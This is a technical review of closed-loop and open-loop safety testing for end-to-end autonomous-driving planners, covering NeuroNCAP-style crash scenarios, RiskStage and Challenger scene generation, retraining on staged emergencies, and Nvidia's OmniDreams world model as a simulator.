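Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the attacker's position, heading and speed. A run without a collision earns five points. Otherwise the score depends on the impact speed $v_i$, compared with the speed $v_r$ at which the vehicles would have met if the car had done nothing:

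$$\text{score} = 4\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right).$$

If braking cuts a head-on impact from 20 to 15 metres per second, the run earns one point.

### The first results

The team tested two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. After planning a path, UniAD normally adjusts it to avoid the places where it predicts other vehicles will be. VAD does not, but the team tested both planners with and without this correction. For comparison, they also wrote a simple rule that keeps the car at constant speed and brakes if UniAD detects an object less than two seconds ahead.

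| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | All collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 2.65 |
| UniAD, as released | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 1.84 |
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD, as released | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 2.75 |

In open-loop tests on the original recordings, only 0.21% of UniAD's plans and 0.11% of VAD's led to a collision within three seconds. Those recordings contain no imminent crash, and the planner doesn't control the car in them, so comparing them with the staged scenarios can't separate the effect of the hazard from the effect of closed-loop driving. The comparison does show that a near-perfect score in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how a planner will handle emergencies.

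Missed detections explain few of the crashes. When the attacker was 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD detected it in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the type of scenario. The braking rule used the same detections and hit far fewer stationary vehicles. Missed detections partly explain VAD's crashes in side scenarios, because its perception range extends only 15 metres to each side and it missed about a third of the attackers 15 to 25 metres away.

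The correction helps, but it adjusts each point on the path separately and sometimes pushes the points to the wrong side of the attacker, so the car accelerates into it.

### Later scores, and Challenger

Newer planners do better. In February 2025, *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reported a frontal score of 2.38 as the best so far. Seyam and colleagues later measured 3.69 for SparseDrive, whose overall collision rate was 28.0%.

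Scores from different teams are hard to compare, however. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports a collision rate of 52.7% for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, almost twice as high. In those tests, SparseDrive hit the stationary vehicle in 56.3% of runs, whereas Seyam and colleagues' score of 4.94 out of 5 means that it almost never did in theirs. Different checkpoints or settings might explain the difference. The *CriticalScenes* figure for UniAD, 66.7%, is close to the original 68.7%, so the benchmark itself probably hasn't changed much. The safest comparisons are between models that the same team tested in the same way.

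*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) staged close encounters in open loop, using generated video instead of a reconstruction. The program makes one vehicle in a nuScenes scene drive aggressively, for example by cutting in, and a diffusion model renders the new scene for six cameras. As a control, the same model also rendered the original, uneventful scenes. The table gives the collision rate, averaged over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds.

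| Planner | Real video | Rendered, no attacker | Rendered, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The paper's headline result is a 26-fold increase in VAD's collision rate, from 0.26% to 7.05%, but part of that increase comes from the rendering. Compared with the rendered control, VAD's collision rate is 19 times as high and SparseDrive's is about 7 times as high. These multiples are large partly because the starting rates are tiny, and even VAD avoided a collision in 93% of cases.

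### How RiskStage builds a scenario

In Challenger, the attacker must come close to the recorded path of the car without touching it, so a planner that simply copies the human driver will pass. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskStage*, turned this rule around in November 2026. Their attacker must hit the car if it follows the recorded path, but some other path must avoid the crash. RiskStage builds its scenarios in five steps:

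1. A trained network converts the camera images into a Gaussian-splatting model of the street. This takes 22 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for methods that fit each scene separately. The network also labels each Gaussian as road, vehicle and so on, which gives the program a map of where cars can drive.
2. The program looks for places around the car where an attacker could start, and ranks them by how well the position, heading and speed suit the road and traffic.
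3. A diffusion model trained on real driving proposes 256 paths for the attacker. The program scores them, makes random variations on the best ones and repeats this for five rounds.
4. For each path, the program tries out combinations of braking, accelerating and steering that might save the tested car. It keeps the scenario only if at least one of them works.
5. The program adds one of ten three-dimensional vehicle models to the street, choosing one whose colour suits the scene, and renders all the cameras. A diffusion model then adjusts the light and colour in frames where the new vehicle is clearly visible.

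The score in step 3 steers the search towards crashes that a driver can avoid. Let $c$ be 1 if the attacker hits the car on its recorded path and 0 if it misses, and let $f$ be 1 if the car could have escaped a crash. Let $d$, between 0 and 1, measure how far away the attacker stays. The relevant part of the score, where lower is better, is

$$s = (1-c)(1+d) + 3c(1-f).$$

An avoidable crash scores 0, a miss scores between 1 and 2, and an unavoidable crash scores 3. Lower scores are better, so the search ranks a miss above an unavoidable crash.

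RiskStage takes 112 seconds of computing on average to produce a valid scenario, compared with 1,247 seconds for Challenger. It found at least one valid scenario for 119 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes. These 119 became the test scenarios, and 549 from the 700 training scenes became the training scenarios.

### What RiskStage found

Xie and colleagues first trained UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive a little further on renderings of the original scenes to adapt them to rendered images. They then ran an open-loop test and counted the plans that would lead to a collision within three seconds. The collision rates were 19.1% to 21.4% on the test set with attackers, compared with 1.7% to 2.2% on the original scenes.

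These figures somewhat understate the effect of an attacker, because the team included 31 original scenes with no attacker to keep the test set at 150. If the models crash in those scenes at their usual rate, they crash in about 24% to 26% of the other 119. Even these rates are averages over the whole scene, including moments when the attacker is no threat.

The team also ran the released models on scenes from Challenger and from SafeMVDrive, another program that generates video of near-collisions. The results show how much the ranking of planners depends on who made the scenes:

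| Planner | RiskStage | Challenger | SafeMVDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.5% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
| VAD | 20.4% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 18.8% | 4.2% | 44.8% |

DiffusionDrive is by far the safest of the three on Challenger and by far the most dangerous on SafeMVDrive. The SafeMVDrive figures come from only 31 original scenes, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Yang and colleagues found, when they erased pedestrians, that DiffusionDrive tends to plan short paths. This might explain part of the difference, since short paths would help if the danger is ahead and hurt if it comes from behind.

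### Retraining on RiskStage's scenarios

If planners fail because they have rarely seen an emergency, training on staged emergencies should help. For this training, RiskStage supplies a safe path for each dangerous moment. Xie and colleagues trained each model on five mixtures of data, with the share of examples from the dataset with attackers ranging from 0% to 100%.

They tested the results in open loop on their own 150 test scenes and in closed loop on ten scenarios in an adapted version of HUGSIM, a simulator based on Gaussian splatting. *HUGSIM* (2024) introduced it with more than 400 scenarios from four datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo's. (Nvidia's NuRec simulator also uses reconstructed drives, and serves as a comparison for the world model OmniDreams.)

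HUGSIM's main measure, the HD-Score, multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by the average quality of its driving. At each step, the quality is

$$p = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{7},$$

where the terms stand for no collision (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), keeping enough time to a possible collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A car that completes half its route safely but uncomfortably scores $0.5 \times 5/7 \approx 0.36$. The full benchmark is still hard. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports an HD-Score of 0.301 over 436 scenarios for a recent planner that had no training in HUGSIM.

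| Share from the attack dataset | Collisions: UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive | HD-Score: UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 21.4% | 19.1% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 17.9% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 17.0% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 16.7% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

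The open-loop gain is consistent but small. With the full attack dataset, collisions fall by a relative 9% to 12%, or about two percentage points, and the models still crash in about one case in six. The released VAD model had a collision rate of 20.4%, and extra training on rendered images raised it, so half of VAD's gain only offsets that increase.

In closed loop, the best results come from a mixture of 25% or 50%, and UniAD does worse with 75% or 100% than with none. At 75%, UniAD's comfort score falls from 0.81 to 0.40 and it leaves the drivable area more often, which suggests that it has learned to swerve and brake too readily. The way RiskStage renders its training images may contribute, because they show the road from the recorded path and so give the model no examples of what to do once it has begun to swerve.

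These closed-loop results are too few to support firm conclusions. Each HD-Score is an average over ten scenarios, so one scenario going from complete failure to perfect driving raises it by 0.1, more than UniAD's best gain. Each model was also trained only once. A higher HD-Score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, either. VAD's score was highest at 50% because it stayed on the road more and drove further, even though its collision term was slightly worse than at 0% (0.514 against 0.547).

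### Scenes made to defeat one planner

Seyam and colleagues got a larger improvement with only 50 scenes per planner by aiming each scene at that planner's own weaknesses. The obvious way to do this is to repeatedly change the attacker's movements slightly, render the video, and check whether the planner comes closer to crashing. They estimated that this would take about 4,300 hours on a graphics processor.

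They avoided the cost by making a copy of the planner that needs no images. It keeps the planner's own decision-making part $h$, with its weights frozen, and replaces the part that interprets images with a small network $A$. This network takes a list $b$ of the positions and movements of everything in the scene. Training makes $A(b)$ match the features $z$ that the real planner extracts from its cameras, and makes the copy's path match the real planner's path $\tau$:

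$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert A(b)-z\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert h(A(b))-\tau\rVert^2.$$

Because every part of the copy is differentiable, the program can calculate which small change in the attacker's steering or acceleration would bring a collision closer. It keeps the best attack for each combination of timing and approach angle so it doesn't keep finding the same crash. The search took about 30 hours per planner, and the team rendered only the final 50 scenes.

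The copy predicts collisions only roughly. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, 60% of the collisions it predicted for SparseDrive and 67% of those it predicted for DiffusionDrive occurred, and it missed nearly half of the actual collisions. On the finished attack scenes, SparseDrive crashed in 32 of 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26.

The next table compares collision rates on NeuroNCAP before and after retraining. It includes the results of Theocharous and colleagues, who trained SparseDrive and UniAD on 100 scenarios from CriticalScenes. Their program also rebuilds nuScenes streets and adds an attacker and an escape path, but it doesn't target a particular planner.

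| Planner | Training scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Aimed at SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| SparseDrive | Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| DiffusionDrive | Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | Aimed at SparseDrive | 37.5% | 30.8% |
| SparseDrive | CriticalScenes | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| UniAD | CriticalScenes | 66.7% | 65.2% |

Each planner improved most when it trained on scenes made against itself. When trained on the other planner's scenes, SparseDrive kept more than three-quarters of its gain, but DiffusionDrive kept only about a third. DiffusionDrive's 30.8% after training on SparseDrive's scenes is the same figure Seyam and colleagues got from simple scripted attacks with the same kind of escape path, so scenes aimed at another planner helped it no more than the scripted attacks did. With only two planners, it is unclear which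 is typical.

Scenes that one planner fails may be easy for another, and may become easy for the same planner once it has trained on them. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by retesting the model after every round of training and building the next scenes around its current failures.

Open-loop gains can be misleading. On 20 CriticalScenes scenarios that UniAD had not trained on, retraining cut its average distance from the escape path at three seconds from 16.8 metres to 2.0, but it crashed almost as often as before in closed loop. SparseDrive's distance from the reference path rose from 2.0 metres to 2.4, yet its closed-loop collisions nearly halved. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive learned more because they had added evasive manoeuvres to the fixed list of paths it chooses from. Training was also necessary,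 since adding the manoeuvres without retraining raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

Two details make SparseDrive's improvement less impressive. The team used the version from the second of five rounds of training because it had the best closed-loop performance. If they measured that performance on NeuroNCAP, the 28.2% figure makes the planner look better than it is. Retraining also increased the planner's distance from the human driver's path at three seconds in ordinary nuScenes driving, from 0.95 metres to 1.62.

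### Views that no camera recorded

NeuroNCAP's images become less accurate when the tested car moves far from the recorded route or comes very close to another vehicle. This happens when the car swerves or is about to crash, so the images are least accurate at the moments that determine the test result.

RiskStage's own measurements indicate the size of the loss. Its reconstructions reach a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, of 34.1 decibels for images the network received and 23.1 for images the team held back. The squared pixel error is therefore roughly twelve times as large for the held-back images.

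The effect on driving is harder to measure. Ljungbergh and colleagues replaced real images with rendered ones along the recorded route and found that UniAD detected objects equally well, while VAD's detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) tested several object detectors and a network that draws road maps on both real and rendered images. They found that FID and LPIPS, which measure image similarity using a trained network's features rather than comparing pixel by pixel, were good indicators of how differently a network would behave on the two. They also trained the networks to tolerate rendering faults, which made them more consistent and sometimes improved their results on real images.

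That remedy suits developers who are training a model, but it changes the model under test. Testers evaluating a finished planner have to improve the scene instead. Theocharous and colleagues record the directions from which the cameras captured each vehicle and reject attacks that would show a side the cameras missed. They then repair the images with a diffusion model and check that a planner can still detect the attacking vehicle. The planner SparseDrive detected it in 96.3% of the frames where it was within 35 metres and not hidden.

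Such selection rules out the strangest situations, because no recording shows every side of a car that is about to spin. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses these extreme edits. In an ordinary reconstruction, moving a vehicle leaves a hole where it stood, and the vehicle keeps the light and shadows of its old position. ReinDriveGen first combines the lidar points from many frames, and a trained network fills in the missing sides of each vehicle. The user can then turn or move the vehicle freely. A video diffusion model turns the edited point cloud into video, using a real frame from the recording as a guide to the street's appearance.

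The diffusion model was trained only on normal traffic, so its first attempts at a spinning car look distorted, and no real video exists to correct them. The model therefore generates 16 versions of each scene, and a second network, trained to pick the better-looking of two vehicle images, compares them. Versions that win most of their comparisons earn a high reward, and the diffusion model learns to produce more like them. The resulting vehicle looks more convincing, but the diffusion model has invented its hidden sides, and the reward measures only appearance, not whether a planner would react to the vehicle as it would to a real one.

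### Collisions that no driver could avoid

In RiskStage, 15.0% of the collisions had no solution when the search considered only the attacker, about the same share as Seyam and colleagues rejected. The share fell to 1.0% when the search also considered the road and other traffic. In an unfiltered test of this kind, about one crash in seven might therefore count against the planner even though nobody could have prevented it.

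NeuroNCAP relies on generous timing rather than an automatic check. To move sideways by a distance $w$ and end up straight again, a car can accelerate sideways for half the time and slow down for the other half. With sideways acceleration $a$, this takes

$$t = 2\sqrt{w/a}.$$

Moving 3 metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared takes 1.7 seconds. A frontal scenario allows about four seconds, so an alert driver with free space beside the lane should be able to get out of the way.

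Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends on how well the driver is assumed to drive. RiskStage allows accelerations of up to 9.43 metres per second squared, a figure from braking tests with summer tyres, and lets the escape begin as soon as the attacker starts moving. A car can move 2 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds at that limit, but needs 1.4 seconds at 4 metres per second squared. A scenario that leaves one second would therefore count as solvable, although most drivers would crash. Seyam and colleagues' rule is stricter because it includes a one-second reaction delay.

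The attacker must obey the same physical limits. Xie and colleagues found that 41.9% of Challenger's moving attackers exceeded the 9.43 acceleration limit at some point, compared with 3.3% of their own attackers. They estimated acceleration from positions half a second apart, which is imprecise, but the difference is large.

### From the simulator to the road

A lower collision rate in staged scenes doesn't establish that a car will crash less on real roads. If hazard $i$ occurs $r_i$ times per mile and the car crashes in a share $q_i$ of those cases, its overall crash rate is

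$$R = \sum_i r_i q_i.$$

A staged test estimates $q_i$ for a few hazards but does not estimate $r_i$. Suppose a car meets a hazard of the NeuroNCAP type once in 100,000 miles, and retraining cuts its crash rate there from 28.0% to 12.2%. That prevents 0.16 crashes per 100,000 miles. If the retrained car also brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles, and 2% of those stops cause a rear-end collision, the stops add 0.2 crashes over the same distance, and the car is more dangerous than before. The ordinary nuScenes test would probably miss this because it is open-loop and far too short.

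The staged hazards also vary little. NeuroNCAP has one vehicle on a collision course, no pedestrians and no rain. That vehicle follows a fixed path however the tested car behaves, whereas a real driver who has drifted out of lane may well steer back. A planner could learn to avoid the simulated vehicle in a way that would fail when the other driver also tries to avoid the collision.

*Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SceneCrafter, a simulator in which other vehicles do react to the tested car. Adding its scenes to real training data raised route completion by 18%, but this was again measured in simulation. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) reports a problem with reactive traffic. Models of other drivers learn from recordings of people, so when the tested car responds to rendered images in a way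 no person would, the traffic around it also stops behaving realistically.

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs difficult moments from real recordings, varies the behaviour of the traffic and trains the driving model further on the results. According to OpenDriveLab, the research group that developed the system with Huawei, the pre-trained model helps to find these moments. Collisions fell by 45.5% in an industrial closed-loop simulator, and a car then drove about 200 kilometres on real roads without the safety driver having to take over.

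This drive shows that the model works in ordinary traffic, but it is much too short to test rare hazards. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without an intervention shows, with 95% confidence, only that interventions happen less than once every 67 kilometres on average. If these roads had the same share of long-tail driving as Waymo's logs, 0.032%, about 64 metres of the drive would have been long-tail.

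A better test would measure how the planner handles real hazards that weren't in its training data, before and after it trains on collisions staged in reconstructed streets. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) comes close in one respect. It used real pedestrian crossings, staged and recorded with a research van, to test a system that predicts the outcome of each possible action before choosing one. But that system was trained on videos of real accidents, so the test doesn't show what a planner can learn from reconstructed collisions. ReactBench-AD's test on photographs of real stationary cars is closer to what is needed, but the planner never drove in it.

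## OmniDreams: a generated world that responds to the driver

Driving world models that respond to the car's actions go back at least to GAIA-1 (2023). According to *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on a newer model, GAIA-1 predicted video piece by piece from text and vehicle actions. Nvidia described a much faster model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (June 2026). OmniDreams can replace the reconstructed street in a closed-loop test, so the images no longer depend on where a camera once drove. In Nvidia's example, a car turns right at a junction where the recorded car went straight on. A reconstruction would contain little of the side street, so its images would soon degrade. OmniDreams generates a plausible side street, which may differ from the real one.

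### What OmniDreams receives

OmniDreams generates video from four inputs:

- The first frame is a photograph from each camera, which sets the initial look of the street.
- A text prompt describes the weather, the light and the time of day.
- A map shows lane lines, crossings, signs and traffic lights as they would look from the camera's position. Each vehicle or pedestrian appears on it as a three-dimensional box, shaded to show which way it faces.
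- A memory of recent frames keeps the new video consistent with what came before.

The planner's steering reaches OmniDreams through the map. If the car moves half a metre to the left, the software redraws the lane lines and boxes from the new position, and OmniDreams generates a street that fits them. OmniDreams therefore determines how things look but, in normal use, not where they are. A van ahead brakes only if its box slows down. The box's movement comes from a recording or a separate traffic program, so other drivers react to the car only if the traffic program makes them. Dobler (2026) reports in *BirdDreams* that Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST have since presented a world model in which the traffic also reacts to the car's manoeuvres.

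The four-camera version keeps only the last 32 frames in memory, just over a second of video, plus the first frame. If a red van disappears behind a lorry for three seconds, the frames that showed it will have left the memory. Its box stays on the map, but the box doesn't record the van's colour, so the van could come back white.

### Training and speed

OmniDreams began as Cosmos-Predict 2.5, Nvidia's general video generator. Nvidia trained it on 16,600 hours of driving video and then on another 4,944 hours with precise maps and boxes. The recordings come from 15 countries.

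Ordinary video generators produce a whole clip at once, so later frames can influence earlier ones. A simulator can't do this, because the planner has not yet decided where the car will go. Nvidia therefore changed the network so that each step depends only on the past.

This creates a problem much like the compounding errors of imitation learning. In training, the network continues real video, but in a simulation it continues its own output, including any flaws. Nvidia's solution resembles DAgger. Nvidia had the network generate long stretches of video from its own earlier frames and trained it to make them more like real video. The same stage of training reduced the number of denoising steps to two.

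With 16 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, OmniDreams generates 16 frames for each of four cameras in 151 milliseconds. That is about 105 frames per second per camera, above the 30 needed for real time. On a single processor, the four-camera version generates only 12 frames per second, while a single-camera version generates 68.

Some of this speedup reduces image quality. A faster program for turning the network's compressed output into pixels raised the single-camera version's FVD from 24.8 to 45.4. The score of an object detector run on the generated video fell only 6%, from 0.400 to 0.376, so a change in FVD may be a poor guide to how a driving model will behave. It is also hard to tell how close 0.400 is to normal without the detector's score on the matching real clips.

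### The loop with Alpamayo

OmniDreams supplies only the camera images, so a closed-loop test needs other software as well. AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator, connects it to programs for the planner, the traffic and the physics. The planner is Alpamayo, the family of VLA models that reacted best to inserted pedestrians in ReactBench-AD. With four cameras, each turn of the loop has five steps:

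1. Alpamayo plans a path from the latest images.
2. AlpaSim calculates how the car will follow this path, and the traffic program plans paths for the other road users.
3. AlpaSim fixes all of these movements for the next 16 frames, a stretch that Nvidia calls a chunk.
4. OmniDreams generates the 16 frames for every camera.
5. AlpaSim passes on each image at the moment when a real camera would have taken it. When the chunk ends, Alpamayo plans again.

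At 30 frames per second, a chunk lasts 533 milliseconds. That is simulated time, so a faster computer wouldn't shorten it. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels $15 \times 0.533 = 8$ metres before it can react to anything that appears at the start of a chunk. If hazards appear at random moments, it travels 4 metres on average before it can react.

In Alpamayo 1.5's standard test, the planner makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the table shows the longest distance it can cover before it reacts, and the total distance it needs to stop if it then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

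| Time between plans | Distance before reacting | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (standard test) | 1.5 m | 15.6 m |
| 267 ms (OmniDreams, one camera) | 4.0 m | 18.1 m |
| 533 ms (OmniDreams, four cameras) | 8.0 m | 22.1 m |

If a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead at the start of a chunk, a planner that brakes as soon as it can would stop in time in the standard test. In the four-camera version of OmniDreams, the delay alone would cause the same planner to hit the child at about 5.7 metres per second.

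Other road users can't change course during a chunk either. If two cars approach each other at 15 metres per second each, the gap closes by 16 metres before either can respond. OmniDreams is therefore least reliable for sudden hazards, when half a second matters most. Testers could measure the effect by running the same planner twice in a reconstructed street, once with a plan every 100 milliseconds and once with a plan every 533. A reconstructed street allows this because a renderer can draw it at any moment. Nvidia hopes that future world models will generate one frame at a time.

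### Objects that are not on the map

To test a planner on a rare obstacle, a tester might use an image editor to add a deer to the first frame. The frame then shows a deer, but the map has no box for it. OmniDreams has learned to associate moving objects with boxes, so the two inputs conflict. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that such objects often look distorted and move inconsistently.

The tester could add a box for the deer, but would have to write a believable path for it. OmniDreams was also trained on boxes around vehicles and people, so it might render the deer as a vehicle or a person.

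Nvidia instead trained another version of OmniDreams while randomly removing the boxes of moving road users from the map, though parked vehicles kept theirs. The target video still showed the road users whose boxes were missing, so the network had to learn to keep an object in the scene by looking at earlier frames. An animal painted into the first frame can then stay in the video and move without a box.

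This fix makes the scene harder to use as a test. The tester no longer decides where the animal goes, and AlpaSim can't check for a collision with the animal because it has no position for it. Someone would have to work out the position from the finished images, with the same risk of error as in ExceptionDrive. A network that has learned to draw traffic where the map shows none may also add vehicles the tester didn't ask for.

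Nvidia's only evidence for the method is example pictures. They show that an inserted object can persist, but not how often it does or whether a planner reacts to it. Alpamayo 1.5 often fails to avoid even inserted pedestrians, so if it failed to avoid a generated deer, the failure might have nothing to do with how rare deer are.

### Replacing an object, or moving a familiar one

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid the contradiction by replacing an object instead of adding one. They edit the front camera's first frame to turn a bus into a cement mixer or a lorry loaded with trees. The model fills in the other cameras' views and generates the frames that follow. The bus's box stays on the map and guides the new vehicle, so the tester always knows where the vehicle is. However, the rare object has to fit the size and movement of something already in the scene. A mattress sliding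 across two lanes, for example, couldn't take over a bus's box. The evidence for this method is also pictures, taken one second into the video.

Cheng and colleagues did measure the results of a second method, which teaches the model a particular rare object. They had fewer than five clips of lorries carrying trees in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. They trained a small set of added weights on an even mix of these clips and ordinary driving, and left the main network unchanged. The adapted model then generated 500 ten-second clips of such lorries. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the lorries in a test set. When the training data also included the 500 generated clips, it found 69.7%. Its score on ordinary traffic barely changed.

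The test set contains 99 labelled boxes, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69. The gain is large, but the boxes may show only a few different lorries, some of which the generator may have learned from. The comparison also did not include a detector trained on extra copies of the few real clips, which might have achieved part of the gain with less effort. The experiment tested a detector rather than a planner.

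M4World also includes a check that could work on any generated test scene. It uses a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the part of the image inside each requested box. The model found an object of the right type in 90.6% of cases in generated scenes, compared with 95.4% in real video. It found that the object matched a reference picture in 62.7% of cases, compared with 87.0% in real video. These figures are for ordinary traffic, and the rates may well be lower for rare objects.

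*HelloWorld* takes a third approach and changes what familiar road users do. The team keeps the road and the car's path but alters the boxes or the description of the scene. In one example, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked bus. Pedestrians, buses and motorbikes are common in training data, so the inputs need not contradict each other. But the method suits unusual behaviour better than unfamiliar objects, and the evidence is again pictures. The team warns that text, path and map can still conflict, and that no rule determines which takes precedence.

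| | OmniDreams | M4World | HelloWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the rare event enters | Object painted into the first frame | Object replaces a vehicle in the first frame | Changed boxes or scene description |
| What guides its later movement | The network's own prediction | The replaced vehicle's box | Boxes and description |
| Cameras in the speed test | 4 | 6, plus lidar | 7 |
| Frames per second, per camera | 105 (16 GB300 processors) | 2.3 (8 A100 processors) | 0.8 (8 processors) |
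| Needed for real time | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The speeds were measured on different hardware and at different image sizes, so they allow only a rough comparison of the systems. A slow world model can still test a planner, because the simulated clock waits for the images, but each test takes longer and costs more.

HelloWorld's team also connected their model to Alpamayo 1.5 and showed example drives, but they state that it is not a validated closed-loop simulator. One reason for caution is that the generated view can drift from the path the model was told to follow. The team estimated the camera's path from generated ten-second clips and found that it differed from the requested path by an average of 4.9 metres for the slow version and 1.9 metres for the faster version trained to imitate it. Part of this difference may come from the program that estimated the path. If the rest is real, the simulator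 could place the car in the middle of its lane while the images show it near the edge. The planner would then steer to correct an error that doesn't exist, and the simulator would record the car as leaving its lane.

### Whether OmniDreams ranks planners correctly

Nvidia tested whether OmniDreams leads to the same conclusions about planners as NuRec, AlpaSim's usual renderer, which reconstructs scenes with Gaussian splatting. Nvidia ran four planners through 501 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, once with images from each renderer, and kept the traffic program, physics and starting positions the same. With both renderers, the planners made a new plan only every 533 milliseconds, so the chunk delay could not favour either one.

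One of the four planners is OmniDreams' own network, which Nvidia trained to output a path. The other three are versions of Alpamayo 1.5 that use four cameras, two cameras and one camera. Nvidia counted every collision or departure from the road as an incident. With both renderers, the planner derived from OmniDreams had the fewest incidents, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, then two, then one. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world when developers compare planners.

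Four planners can be ranked in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ orders, so a random order would match NuRec's one time in 24. Even that makes the match look more impressive than it is, because most people would expect Alpamayo to drive better with more cameras. If we assume that part of the order, only the fourth planner's place is uncertain, and a random guess would get it right one time in four.

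The fourth planner is also an awkward choice for this test because its network previously learned to generate driving video, so it may handle OmniDreams' images unusually well. That could exaggerate its lead in OmniDreams, though it can't explain why the planner also came first with NuRec. Planners from other developers would make a better test. One candidate is the small open planner in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which trains in under a day on eight processors and scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

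An incident counts only if it happens within 4 metres of the path that the recorded car took. Nvidia follows this rule because NuRec's images are reliable that close to the path, which makes NuRec a reasonable substitute for the real recording. But the rule leaves out wide swerves and wrong turns, where a generated world would be most useful. For example, it excludes a crash in which the car swerves 5 metres off the recorded path to avoid a lorry and hits a wall.

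NuRec is also a simulator, so the experiment shows only that two simulators agree. It supports a claim about real driving only as far as results from NuRec do. For example, if both renderers made distant brake lights too dim, their results could match and still be wrong about real driving.

Planners could also rank in the same order with NuRec and OmniDreams but have different incident rates. Suppose four planners had incidents in 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of scenes with NuRec, and in 8%, 12%, 16% and 20% with OmniDreams. The order would be the same, but each rate would be twice as high with OmniDreams. A developer could still use OmniDreams to choose the best planner, but couldn't rely on it to estimate how often that planner fails.

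Such comparisons can rest on few collisions. In a separate NuRec test of 574 scenes, with a new plan every 100 milliseconds, the planner derived from OmniDreams collided in 4.2% of scenes (about 24) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 6.9% (about 40). Most of the difference comes from collisions at the rear of the car, which occurred in about 17 scenes for the OmniDreams planner and 30 for Alpamayo. Frontal collisions occurred in about five and six scenes, respectively. If the traffic replays its recorded movements, a vehicle behind can't brake for a car that drives more slowly than the original did. Alpamayo's extra rear collisions may therefore reflect slower driving rather than more dangerous driving.

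The 501 scenes are also ordinary recordings, without painted-in animals or other rare objects. The matching order is some evidence that OmniDreams renders normal traffic well enough to compare planners, but it doesn't validate the scenes that testers most want to generate. To validate those, Nvidia would have to find recordings of real rare objects, recreate the same situations in OmniDreams and check whether planners respond the same way.

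Outsiders can only guess which objects are OOD for Alpamayo because, as KE:SAI point out, Nvidia has released Alpamayo 1's weights but not its 80,000 hours of training data. The planner and the world model may also share some gaps, since one company trained both. If neither was trained on overturned tankers, one would be hard for OmniDreams to draw and hard for Alpamayo to recognise, and a failure wouldn't show which model caused it. This concern also applies to Nvidia's newer models. Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia opened to commercial use on 4 August 2026, builds on a model from the company's Cosmos 3 family, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* (2026). In November, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) presented world models from the same family.

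### How the images change with time and distance

OmniDreams' video becomes less realistic the longer it runs, because each chunk builds on the one before it. Nvidia divided 20-second videos into four parts and compared each part with the same collection of real video. The table gives the FVD before and after an extra round of training with a teacher network that takes in longer stretches of video.

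| Part of the video | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | 109.3 | 95.5 |
| 5–10 seconds | 183.0 | 151.0 |
| 10–15 seconds | 258.3 | 202.5 |
| 15–20 seconds | 409.2 | 268.4 |

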